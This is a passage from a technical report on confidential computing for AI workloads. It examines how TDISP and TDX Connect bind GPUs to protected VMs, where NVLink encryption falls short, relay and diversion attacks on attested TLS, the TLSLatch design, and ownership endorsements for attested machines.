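6. If the hashes match and the VM approves of the contents, it accepts the device. This activates two mappings that were pending until then, one for the VM's access to the device's registers and one for the device's access to private memory.
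7. The VM asks to start the device, and the TDX module sends the command that puts it into its running state.

If anyone changes the locked configuration, the device enters an error state, in which it must not expose the VM's data. While running, the device marks its memory requests with a flag inside the encrypted stream. The IOMMU, the part of the processor that controls which memory a device can reach, lets only flagged requests into private memory and looks up their permissions in tables that the TDX module controls. The module also ensures that each interface belongs to only one VM at a time.

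IDE can encrypt either each hop between neighbouring PCIe ports or the whole route from the processor to the device. TDX Connect encrypts the whole route, so switches between the CPU and GPU handle only ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that a switch that cannot pass the encrypted stream through prevents the use of TDISP.

AMD's design has the same unlocked, locked, running and error states. It differs mainly in how the evidence reaches the VM. In Intel's design, the untrusted host delivers the evidence, and the hash reveals any change. An AMD VM gets it through the Secure Processor, over a cryptographically protected channel.

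### Which step exposes a substituted GPU

In the relay described earlier, the operator connects its own device and presents a report from GPU Y, the protected GPU in another machine. With TDX Connect, the relay fails at the hash comparison in step 5 because the TDX module stored the hash of what the connected device sent, and Y's evidence doesn't match it.

Other substitutions would fail at different steps:

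| What the operator does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connects its own device and gives the VM Y's certificates and measurements | The hashes don't match |
| Connects its own device, which presents certificates the operator made | The hashes match, and the VM has to reject the certificates |
| Connects its own device, which presents Y's certificates | The handshake fails, because the device can't sign with Y's key |
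| Forwards the whole handshake to Y | The handshake succeeds, but Y gets the IDE keys and the connected device can't decrypt the traffic |
| Replaces the GPU after the VM has accepted it | The new device lacks the IDE keys, and the VM has not accepted it |

An operator who forwards the handshake to Y could also try to forward the encrypted bus traffic there. As with a relayed H100 session, this would change where the work runs but not expose the data.

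The draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA requires any GPU that arrives after attestation to be blocked, but doesn't specify who should block it. TDISP helps with this because a new GPU can't reach the VM's private memory unless the VM accepts it.

### What the VM still has to check

The hash comparison shows only that the VM has the evidence the connected device sent. A fake device with certificates it made itself would pass. The VM therefore also has to check that the certificates chain to a manufacturer it trusts and that the measurements are acceptable.

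Intel repeatedly assigns this job to the VM, although the published specification still contains a drafting note with the question of whether it belongs to the tenant or the hypervisor. It should belong to the tenant, because the operator controls the hypervisor. AMD lets the VM delegate the certificate check to a remote party authorized to approve devices. A customer that knew which GPUs to expect could use this to admit only those.

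The VM also has to read the interface report. The hypervisor maps the device's registers into the VM's address space, and AMD warns that it could map them out of order, with gaps or to a different device. In that last case, the VM could approve a genuine GPU and then send its commands to another device. Once an AMD VM has confirmed the mapping, it has the Secure Processor mark those memory pages as validated, and the hypervisor then can't change their assignment without causing an error in the VM.

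The measurements may also be out of date, because the host can store the document from step 2 and give it to any VM that later uses the device, and the firmware may have changed since. Intel therefore lets the VM send a nonce and request new measurements, which the device signs together with the nonce. This request also passes through the host, which could forward the nonce to GPU Y. To detect this, the VM must verify the new signature with the public key from the certificate it has already checked, not one from a certificate that arrives with the new measurements.

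Finally, the VM needs a rule for devices that don't offer TDISP. In Intel's design, a device starts out unprotected, and the VM may discover its capabilities through configuration data that the host emulates. An operator could therefore hide the TDISP capability to get the VM to use the device without it. The VM's software has to refuse the device or fall back to the bounce buffer and its checks. When the VM gives up a device, it should also check with the TDX module that the connection has ended. If it relied on the host and released the memory too early, the device might still be able to read that memory.

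### What is available in 2026

NVIDIA presents TDISP as a feature of its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, but its released support is more limited. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP in one place as an alternative to the bounce buffer that requires a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, and in another as a future feature. According to Gu and colleagues, who cite the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell support encrypted transfers only through staging buffers in that version.

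Later documentation doesn't show a change. NVIDIA's 2026 *Release Notes* for confidential containers list the B200, with one or several GPUs per VM, and the RTX PRO 6000, with one. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, where Linux's ordinary device assignment mechanism gives each VM a single GPU, but it doesn't list TDISP. In May 2026, Red Hat reported testing the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 for confidential computing in its container platform, and it didn't describe TDISP support either.

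The processor makers' documents are specifications and don't show a working GPU system. AMD says its white paper describes what the technology is designed to do, and that actual products may differ. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026) defines how a VM asks the host for a trusted device. Intel labels it a work in progress and makes no product commitment in it.

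Linux support is arriving in stages. Gu and colleagues report that version 6.19, released in February 2026, was the first to include PCIe link encryption and device authentication. *PCI/TSM*, the introduction to a set of patches for AMD's technology, gives the plan that developers are following for Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V processors:

| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | IDE encryption, on the host only |
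| 2 | Locking and accepting a device, with the interface report |
| 3 | Protected access to device registers and private memory |
| 4 | Device attestation, with certificates and measurements |

Kardashevskiy wrote the AMD code for phase 1 in *crypto/ccp*. In this phase, the Secure Processor opens the SPDM session and manages IDE. Kardashevskiy (2026) posted the VM's part of phase 2 in *coco/sev-guest* in February 2026. Under this plan, a VM can accept a device before Linux gives the VM the certificates and measurements needed to judge it. A system that stopped at phase 2 or 3 could encrypt the bus and lock the device's configuration without knowing whose device it was.

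Customers in late 2026 should therefore assume that a confidential GPU uses a bounce buffer and that its binding to the VM depends on NVIDIA's driver, unless their provider documents otherwise.

### What a remote customer can see

The VM and the TDX module carry out the comparison that exposes borrowed evidence, and only the VM learns the result. Kostal and colleagues list what a verifier can extract from a TDX report, and the list includes nothing about the devices the VM has accepted.

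The VM can pass the device's measurements on to the customer. Intel's design keeps the device's signature on them so that a remote verifier can check them without trusting the connection that delivered them. If one component of the device manages the SPDM session while a more trusted one holds the signing key, the signature also prevents the first from inventing measurements. But GPU Y would sign equally valid measurements, so the signature doesn't show the customer which GPU the VM accepted.

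The customer has to infer that from the CPU report, as with an H100, so the report's measurements must cover the code that checks the device and refuses it if a check fails. The same code could identify the accepted GPU in the report data field.

TDISP makes this inference easier to support. With an H100, it depends on undocumented details of NVIDIA's driver, whereas with TDX Connect the customer needs to know that the VM makes a specified call to the TDX module and acts on the result. An operator who can forge CPU reports, as in TEE.fail, would still defeat the inference.

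The format of today's results has few places to record this information. In the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the claim about a GPU report's purpose can distinguish TDISP from the bounce buffer, but not one GPU from another. The draft's claim that all components are bound to each other would be a natural place to record a successful TDISP check, although the draft doesn't connect the two.

Red Hat's sample token doesn't confirm which GPU it covers either. Red Hat's Trustee software checks both the CPU and GPU reports before it releases a key, and the sample token gives both devices the status "affirming". But both score 0 for "instance-identity", a category in which only scores from 2 to 31 count as affirming.

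### Links between GPUs

TDISP and IDE protect the PCIe connection between a GPU and the processor. When a model is spread across several GPUs, much of the data instead travels between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, and through NVSwitch chips. On the H100 system that Gu and colleagues used, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches.

In Protected PCIe mode, the eight-GPU arrangement for Hopper, traffic on these links is unencrypted. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise the data, but listed several obstacles. An analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol may be hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might slow the system or corrupt enough data for the user to notice. The reply described the mode as an explicit trade-off between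 performance and security.

These obstacles are reasonable against a technician with a few minutes in the server room, but weaker against a host operator who owns the server and has months to work on it. TEE.fail also showed that tapping a fast memory bus could cost far less than previously assumed, though nobody has shown the same for NVLink.

NVIDIA says that attestation for Protected PCIe measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. In its *Attestation* guide, switch attestation is a separate procedure with its own requirements, so a program that attests only the GPUs gets no signed evidence from the switches. NVIDIA doesn't describe GPUs checking each other's certificates. The GPUs in this mode therefore depend on the VM to detect an impostor, and a VM that skips the check could let its GPUs send unencrypted data to an unverified device.

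Blackwell adds NVLink encryption, which NVIDIA advertises for up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated hardware encrypts the traffic at close to the full speed of the link. The feature came after the GPUs. One user reported that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and a later reply confirmed that it worked on B200 systems with driver 590.

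Gu and colleagues explain that encrypting data between GPUs requires separate keys for each pair, and a group of eight has 28 pairs. Because a GPU can't read another GPU's protected memory directly, the sender would encrypt the data and put it in another bounce buffer, a small unprotected part of GPU memory. The receiver would then copy the data into its own protected region and decrypt it.

Encryption keeps out an eavesdropper, but it protects the data from a substituted GPU only if the keys went to the right devices. NVIDIA's public descriptions don't explain how Blackwell GPUs obtain these keys or whether they authenticate each other. The driver in the VM already has a session with each GPU, so it could distribute the keys. Each GPU would then rely on the VM to verify the others, and the customer would need evidence that the VM had attested all of them before handing out keys. If the GPUs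 instead negotiated keys directly, each would have to check its neighbour's certificate. Otherwise, an operator could insert a device between two GPUs and agree on separate keys with both.

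## Binding the client's TLS connection to the attested machine

A customer learns about the VM, its driver and its GPU from the CPU report. The report helps only if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the VM the report describes. If the connection ends at a server the host operator set up, the operator can present an honest VM's report and read everything the customer sends. Attested TLS is supposed to prevent this. In 2026, researchers showed that a family of attested TLS designs fails if one key leaks, and that some of them fail even without a leak. Engineers still disagree about how much the leaked key matters.

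### The TLS 1.3 handshake

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection in version 1.3 opens with a handshake:

1. The client sends a message called ClientHello, with a random number and a Diffie-Hellman value g^x, its "key share".
2. The server answers with ServerHello, which contains its own random number and key share g^y. Both sides can now compute the secret g^xy, and they encrypt the messages that follow.
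3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a public key and usually the server's name. A certificate authority has signed it.
4. In a message called CertificateVerify, the server signs a hash of all the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
5. Each side sends Finished, a keyed hash of the messages so far, to prove that it has derived the same secrets. The client can then send its data.

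The certificate key identifies the server and often lasts for months, while the values x and y last for one connection and protect its contents. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief who has the certificate key can impersonate the server on new connections but can't decrypt a connection between a client and the real server.

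Both sides derive several keys from g^xy and a hash of the messages up to that point. The handshake keys protect the later handshake messages, and the application keys protect the data. Either side can also derive an exporter, an extra secret specific to this connection that software outside TLS can use.

### Where the report goes

A client that asks for a report over an ordinary TLS connection can still fall for a relay. A valid certificate doesn't rule this out, since, as *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) notes, a malicious service owner can get one. The report therefore has to commit to the connection, and designers have put it in three places:

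| Where the report travels | Example | Report data field | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake, in a certificate made earlier | Intel's RA-TLS | Hash of the server's public key | The way servers get certificates |
| Inside the handshake | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2 | Hash of the server's public key and the client's nonce | TLS itself |
| After the handshake, over the open connection | Exported authenticators | Hash that covers an exporter of the connection | Neither of these |

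The last column follows *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026), which adds that all three designs need changes to the software above TLS.

With RA-TLS, the protected program generates a key pair, requests a report containing the public key's hash, and puts the report in a certificate that it usually signs itself. One certificate can serve many clients, so there is no place for a client's nonce. Sardar (2025) reported to an IETF working group that RA-TLS protected the report's integrity but didn't guarantee its freshness, while the IETF's in-handshake draft did both.

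Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute on their combined data in a confidential VM, shows how the in-handshake version works. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the steps:

1. The client generates a 64-byte nonce and sends it in the ClientHello, in the field that normally names the website.
2. The server in the VM generates a new key pair for this connection and hashes the public key together with the nonce.
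3. It requests a CPU report with that hash in the report data field and embeds the report in a new certificate.
4. The client takes the public key from the certificate, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the report. It also checks the report's signature and measurements.
5. The server's CertificateVerify signature shows that it holds the private key.

The client disables the usual certificate check because no public authority has signed this certificate. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in their replacement check would leave the connection unverified.

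Exported authenticators are an IETF standard for presenting a certificate over an already open connection. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) shows how to attach an attestation report to one. After an ordinary handshake, the client sends a request containing a value unique within the connection. The server requests a report that covers this value and an exporter, then returns the report with a certificate, a signature and a keyed hash. The client checks all of these before sending any secrets.

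In-handshake attestation has a practical advantage. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), the current in-handshake draft, argues that its security doesn't depend on application code, which tends to be less secure than widely shared libraries. The client has verified the server by the time the handshake finishes. If the report comes after the handshake, an application that doesn't wait for it can send its secrets to an unverified server.

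Sardar replies that a client with a long-running connection needs new reports from time to time, so it needs a way to request them after the handshake anyway. A client that wants only one report can request it right after the handshake. Sardar co-authored the exported-authenticator proposal.

### Diversion to a different server

Two formal analyses have shaped this debate. Both use ProVerif, a program that takes a precise description of a protocol and searches for ways an attacker who controls the network could defeat the protocol's goals. ProVerif assumes the cryptography is perfect, so it finds flaws in what the messages commit to, not weaknesses in ciphers or bugs in code.

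In the first analysis, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's RA-TLS and an earlier in-handshake draft. Both protocols send the report in place of the usual certificate. The two statements have different contents:

Certificate = Sign_CA(server's name, public key)

Report = Sign_AK(m, public key)

The certificate authority certifies the server's name, while the attestation key signs the measurements m, which don't include that name. The client therefore can't tell from the handshake which server it has reached. An attacker who controls the network can send the client to any machine that runs the same software in a protected environment, and every check will succeed. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura call this diversion.

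A diverted client, unlike the victim of a relay, gets a report that correctly describes the machine at the other end. If that machine's protection is intact, its operator still can't read the data, though the data may now be in a country that the customer's rules exclude. If the attacker has broken the protection, as TEE.fail did with cheap equipment, the attacker can read everything. One broken machine therefore endangers every client of the same software, including clients of providers who guard their own machines well.

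Sardar recommends sending both an ordinary certificate for the name and an attestation report for the environment. This is awkward in TLS 1.3 because the CertificateVerify message carries only one signature. Sheffer and colleagues now also recommend that regular applications combine the certificate and the report.

The certificate keeps outsiders from diverting a connection, but it protects less against the adversary in a relay attack. A host operator who also controls the service's domain can get a valid certificate for any machine. In that case, the client would need evidence about the machine itself.

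### Three levels of binding

The second analysis, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, started from a version of the in-handshake protocol in which the researchers had already fixed diversion. They asked whether the server that obtained the report must share the client's secrets. They expressed this as a correlation between the two ends:

ClientAccepts(e, s) ∧ ServerIssues(e, t) → s = t

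In words, if a client accepts report e on a connection with secret s, and a server issued e on a connection with secret t, then the two secrets are the same. If this can fail, the report may come from a different connection. The property comes in three strengths, depending on which secret s and t stand for:

| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy | The two key shares |
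| G2 | The client's handshake key | g^xy and the complete ClientHello and ServerHello |
| G3 | The client's application key | g^xy and every message up to the server's Finished |

A protocol that meets G3 also meets G2, and one that meets G2 also meets G1. The researchers consider G3 the goal that matters, because the application key encrypts the customer's secret, whereas the client uses its handshake key only for its Finished message.

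They then tried seven values for the report data field, all of which a server can compute during the handshake. The early exporter in this list is a value that TLS derives from the ClientHello alone. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document for the IETF, list where engineers have used each one:

| | Report data field | Users |
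|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's random number from the ClientHello | Meta's private AI service, originally |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| 3 | Early exporter | |
| 4 | Server's public key | |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
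| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

ProVerif found a relay attack on all seven. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), an email to the IETF that covers almost the same list, reports that none of them reached even G1. Since G2 and G3 each imply G1, none reached those either.

None of the seven values depends on the secret g^xy. The early exporter comes closest because TLS computes it, but it covers only the ClientHello, which the client sends before the server contributes a key share. Two different connections can begin with the same ClientHello.

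The researchers' own solution puts a cryptographic binder in the CertificateVerify message and achieves G2. They doubt that a report inside the handshake can achieve G3. The application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the certificate that carries the report. To commit to that key, the report would have to contain a value calculated from the report itself.

### Why a nonce is easier to relay than a key

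All seven values fail in ProVerif, but an attacker needs much more to exploit some than others. If the report data field contains only a nonce, the operator needs just a network connection to a genuine VM. The operator forwards the client's nonce to that VM, as in the relay through GPU Y, and gets back a valid report. It then puts the report in a certificate for its own key pair and completes the handshake, so the client encrypts its data with keys that the operator knows.

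Now suppose the field contains a hash of the VM's public key P, whose private key is S. The operator can still relay the VM's report, but it must then present P, because the client compares the presented key with the hash. The client also uses P to check the CertificateVerify signature, which covers the messages of this handshake, including the operator's key share. The VM signs only the messages of its own connections, so the operator would need S to produce this signature. If the operator instead forwards every message unchanged, the client and the VM agree on g^xy, and the operator carries only ciphertext.

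An operator that has S can itself sign the TLS handshake, so the leaked-key relay described earlier succeeds whether or not the hash includes a nonce.

Besides bugs and keys generated outside the VM, Sardar and colleagues name a weak random number generator as a way to lose S, because it could make S predictable. AMD's Zen 5 processors, for example, had a flaw in which an instruction for generating random numbers could return poor values while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues don't tie this flaw to any particular attested TLS product. The CPU report wouldn't reveal any of these problems, because the processor signs the report data field without interpreting it.

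### How serious the flaw is

The public catalogue of security flaws lists the relay attack against Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's own advisory rated it 7.8. According to the catalogue entry, the attack affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors, and the attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key.

Sardar and colleagues conclude that in-handshake attestation is harmful and that developers must urgently move the report after the handshake. They call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because attacks on the hardware have lower severity scores, such as 5.3 for BadRAM. The comparison is weak, since different organisations assigned these scores under different assumptions. TEE.fail, one way to extract a key such as S, has no score because the chip makers consider physical attacks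 out of scope.

Their count of published advisories also overstates the problem. By September 2026 it had 14 entries, but three of these record the same Cocos AI flaw in three databases, and five record one flaw in five of Privasys's code repositories. The entry with the highest score, between 9 and 10, is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions" and describes a fault in how Edgeless Systems' software checks container images, not in a handshake. Two more critical entries come from Cocos AI, and one of them is a plain coding error that let the client accept a report with an empty report data field.

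Sakurai, who works at the security company Acompany, considers the attack less serious. He argues in *TEE Anchor* that a relay against a design that binds the server's certificate needs a leaked private key, and that such a leak requires a physical attack. This follows from his assumptions, which exclude bugs in the customer's software as outside the hardware's responsibility, and unknown processor flaws because they would defeat the protected environment anyway. His argument therefore doesn't cover a customer whose key leaks through an ordinary software bug.

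Van Lare (2026) wrote *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. He correctly notes that the research broke one way of binding a report to a connection, not the hardware or remote attestation, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. He recommends checking the protected machine first, giving it a shared secret, and then building the connection from that secret, so that a machine that failed the check can't take part.

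This moves the problem to an earlier step. Whoever hands over the secret has to encrypt it to a key and know that the private half is inside the attested machine. Van Lare also claims that an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret because it couldn't attest. But a genuine protected machine in the attacker's hands can attest, which is how diversion works. The secret's owner would also need to check whose machine it is.

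Miladinovic and colleagues at Cocos AI accept that the security of their old design "reduces entirely" to the assumption that the key never leaves the VM. But they point out that they generate a new key for each connection, so an attacker has little time.

An operator who can read the VM's memory can extract the temporary key while the client waits, but can also read the customer's data directly, so no binding would help. Better binding helps when the operator has only the certificate key. That can happen when several servers share one long-lived key, when an administrator keeps a copy, or when a bug leaked the key and nobody noticed. Under the old designs, the operator can then impersonate the VM until somebody replaces the key. With a report that commits to the current connection, the operator would have to steal new secrets for each connection.

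### A secret binder or a public one

Since the binding must cover the current connection, designers have to choose a value that identifies it. Sardar and colleagues insist that this value has to involve a shared secret, and they cite Weinhold and colleagues' design, whose hash covers g^xy. The current in-handshake draft uses only public values. In simplified form, Sheffer and colleagues calculate

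base = F(0, Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello))

binder = F(base, Hash(server's public key))

where F is the function that TLS uses to derive keys. Normally its first input is a secret, but in the first line it is a string of zeros. Anyone who sees the opening messages and the certificate can compute the binder.

According to Sheffer and colleagues, the binder prevents relays because the client and server each contribute a new random number, and neither can control the result alone. Sardar and colleagues reply that relays are still possible because the binder contains no shared secret. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their draft still needs formal validation.

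The disagreement seems to be about who computes the binder. Suppose an operator has stolen the server's key and answers the client itself. Its handshake with the client has a different hash from its handshake with the genuine VM, because the VM picks its own random number and key share. If honest code in the VM computes the binder from its own connection, the VM's report won't match what the client expects. But the draft also allows the TLS software to run outside the protected environment and send a finished binder into it. Sheffer and colleagues warn that a compromised host could then use the environment to sign whatever it submits. They rely on the environment to check the binder against the public key it holds, but an operator who has stolen the matching private key can pass this check. The draft assumes that the private key never leaves the protected environment.

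Several of the same engineers take a more general position in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for attested connections. They write that the value identifying a session may be public or secret, as long as nobody can know it before the session starts. They also describe the interface between the TLS software and the report generator as a critical boundary when the two run in different places. Reddy (2026), a co-author of both documents, conceded in March that checking the report and the private key separately can enable relays, and published another draft to tie the two together.

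### What the affected projects did

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet first told a vendor about the relay on 7 October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. They informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. The projects then responded at different speeds:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Described the attack publicly on 27 February 2026, published its advisory on 23 March, and moved the report after the handshake in version 0.9.0 |
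| Confidential Computing Consortium | Declared its prototype vulnerable on 17 July and archived it on 22 July |
| Earlier IETF draft | Its writers withdrew it on 23 July; Sheffer and colleagues' draft takes a similar approach with a new binder |
| Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast on 29 July |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw on 9 and 10 July, published five advisories on 3 September, and a day later archived the in-handshake code in two libraries and moved to post-handshake attestation |
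| Meta | Changed its specification to include the server's public key as well as a nonce |

In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. Their timeline has no entry for Meta. Meta's new specification should still be an improvement, because an operator would now need the server's private key, whereas forwarding a number used to be enough. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's service without finding the relay, which Sardar attributes to the review's lack of formal methods.

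Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe Cocos AI's replacement. The client and server complete a standard TLS 1.3 handshake, and then the client sends a nonce. The server computes

binder = Hash(public key ‖ Exporter(label, nonce))

and puts this in the report data field. The client computes the exporter on its own side and compares. As in Weinhold and colleagues' design, an operator in the middle fails because its two connections have different secrets, even if it has the certificate key.

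Oina and Miladinovic say that this reaches level 2. It may reach level 3, which requires TLS 1.3's exporter to come from the same secret and the same messages as the application keys, as it does. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on post-handshake attestation, but researchers were still analysing it formally. Cocos AI also published two advisories on 16 August about problems in its in-handshake code, including the one about empty report data fields.

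### TLSLatch

All these designs require changes to the TLS library, the certificates or the application. TLSLatch (Gu, Chen et al., 2026) changes none of them. It also shows what a public binder can achieve and what such a binder depends on.

Gu, Chen and colleagues first sort the attacks by what the attacker has to obtain. In one kind, the attacker needs a service identity that the client accepts and a live protected machine that passes the client's policy. Diversion is of this kind. In the other, the attacker needs the identity and a copy of the private state that the report vouches for, and can then use ordinary hardware. The relay with a stolen key works this way. In many older designs, the certificate key is both the identity and the private state, so a thief gets both at once. TLSLatch separates them by binding the report to the server's key share. The report data field holds

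b = H(role, group, Y)

where Y is the server's key share g^y (no relation to GPU Y), "group" is the mathematical group that the two sides agreed to use, and "role" marks the share as the server's. The role prevents anyone from passing off a report about a client's share as one about a server's.

A small observer program inside the VM watches outgoing network packets and records each key share with the local connection that sent it. A second small program, the gate, runs on the client's computer. It lets the ClientHello through but holds back everything after it. Meanwhile, the client requests a report, computes b from the ServerHello it received, and compares b with the value in the report. If they match and the rest of the report is acceptable, the gate lets all further traffic on that connection through. TLS carries out its normal checks separately.

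Suppose the operator has stolen the certificate key and stands between the client and the VM. It has three options:

| What the operator does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends the client a key share of its own | It needs a report on that share, but the observer reports only on shares that the VM's own connections have sent |
| Passes on the VM's g^y, but sends the VM its own share in place of the client's g^x | The client and the VM compute different secrets. The operator knows only the VM's, so it can't produce a valid Finished message for the client |
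| Forwards everything unchanged | The client and the VM share a secret that the operator can't compute |

In the second case, the operator gets a valid report for g^y, and anyone can compute b. But the operator still can't compute the client's secret, g^xy, because it has neither x nor y. A public value is enough here because only the VM knows the corresponding secret, y.

Gu, Chen and colleagues prove that if the request is a random secret of ℓ bits, an attacker with only the certificate key recovers it with a probability of at most 2^−ℓ, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible term. The proof assumes that nobody can forge reports, that y and the derived keys stay inside the VM, that the client sends nothing before both checks succeed, and that TLS 1.3 is secure. The second assumption matters most. The observer sees packets but not keys, so the client relies on the VM's measured kernel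 and TLS library to have generated g^y inside the VM. If the VM also ran a program that passed along another server's packets, the observer might report that server's key share as the VM's.

The proof covers only full handshakes. TLS also lets a client resume an earlier session or send data in its first message, before the server has supplied a new key share. A client using TLSLatch has to turn off both features.

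The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own kind of confidential VM, and not on TDX or SEV-SNP. TLSLatch added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds to a 1-kilobyte request, and a 64-megabyte transfer took at most 4.6 percent longer than with plain TLS. Generating the report took about 3.4 milliseconds, which limited the server to roughly 270 new connections per second. A batch mode, in which one report covers many connections, reached 2,894 requests per second, or 94 percent of the rate with plain TLS. In that mode, though, the client had already sent its data by the time it learned, more than four seconds later, whether the connections were sound.

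TLSLatch also needs the client's TLS connection to end in the VM, but many cloud services end it at a gateway that distributes requests among servers. Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service therefore has the client encrypt each request a second time, with a key that belongs to an attested machine behind the gateway. The report then has to authenticate that inner key. Because the key is reused for many requests, anyone who copied its private half could use it until the key is replaced.

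### From the VM to the GPU

Even a perfect binding only assures the client that its data arrives in a VM with the expected measurements. The driver then encrypts the data again for the GPU, using keys from a separate session that the TLS binding doesn't cover. The operator could still substitute a device on the bus, and if the VM's software didn't catch this, the operator would receive the weights.

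In both TLSLatch and Cocos AI's new protocol, the report data field commits only to the connection. If measured code added its GPU's identifier to the same hash, as it could with Intel's client library, one CPU signature would cover both the connection and the identifier. The client would then know that the VM on its connection had reported that GPU's identifier.

The client can get a new CPU report for each connection, but the VM may have attested its GPU only at start-up. With post-handshake attestation, the VM could repeat the GPU check each time the client asked, by requesting a new report from the GPU through the driver and including the result in its answer.

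## Verifying who holds the machine and where it is

Even a client whose connection ends in the right VM doesn't know whose computer the VM runs on. After TEE.fail, the client wants evidence that a company it trusts is guarding that computer.

The people who lack this evidence often don't rent from the cloud provider themselves. *Proof of Cloud*, by Rezabek and colleagues, gives the example of an online bank that processes its customers' data in confidential VMs at a reputable provider. The bank knows which provider it rents from, but its customers can't check which one it is.

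CPU reports don't show who holds a machine or where it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a Ritual engineer, gives the example of Google Cloud. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs start with. Anyone can download it and boot it on a TDX server in a basement, and the resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre.

The two reports do differ in one respect, the processor's identifying number. Each Intel or AMD processor has a unique number, which appears in the CPU report or in the chip maker's certificate that accompanies it. But the customer has no trustworthy record of who owns the processor with that number.

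### Certificates from the owner

Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* supplies the record as ordinary certificates, which any organisation can issue for its own machines. The organisation registers each machine once:

1. An administrator takes the machine's CPU report or the chip maker's certificate, checks it against the chip maker's root certificate, and reads out the processor's number.
2. A command-line tool puts the number in a new certificate, with the type of protected environment, such as TDX.
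3. The organisation signs this certificate with a key under its own root and publishes it.

A verifier then adds a few steps to its usual work:

1. It checks the CPU report as before and stops if anything is wrong.
2. It takes the processor's number from the evidence it has just checked.
3. It checks the organisation's certificate against the organisation's root and, optionally, against a list of revoked certificates.
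4. It compares the two numbers and the two environment types.

The certificate covers the processor's number, not its attestation key, because the key changes with every security update. If the certificate covered the key, the organisation would have to reissue all its certificates after each update.

If an attacker presents a report from a machine at home together with the organisation's published certificate, the check fails because the chip numbers differ. It also fails if the attacker has extracted the home machine's signing key and can forge reports, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the number of the chip it came from.

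Sakurai measured the delays on rented cloud machines, repeating each measurement at least 200 times. The extra steps added about 5.2 milliseconds (36 percent) to verifying a TDX report. They added about 5.5 milliseconds for SGX, but this was only a 4.5 percent increase because that test included a call to Microsoft's remote verifier. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for a check that a client makes once per connection.

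The certificates let the customer reject reports from machines outside the list, but an operator can still relay a report from a VM it rents in the endorsed data centre. The customer therefore also needs a report that commits to their own connection.

The customer also has to trust the organisation to guard its machines, buy them through honest channels and keep its list accurate. The mechanism does not check whether the organisation owns a processor before the organisation signs for it. For Intel machines, the tool checks only the certificate that comes with the report, on the assumption that the administrator collected it in a secure building. A dishonest technician could submit the certificate of a machine at home and get that machine endorsed.

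Intel has a similar mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a machine with a given Platform Instance Identity (PIID) belongs to a named owner. Intel's SGX and TDX evidence already contains the PIID. The signer doesn't have to be the owner, and Intel leaves customers to decide which signers to accept for each owner. Verification software must pass on the owner's name without letting it affect the verification result.

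Endorsements are weakest when a machine moves, because they last five years by default and the format has no way to revoke a single one. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, describe a dishonest data centre operator who takes an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine continues to pass verification until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner. The reset gives the machine a new PIID and makes the old endorsements useless. A thief has no reason to perform one, but it helps an honest buyer because any keys extracted earlier belong to the old identity. *TEE Anchor* allows revocation but lists resettable identifiers as future work.

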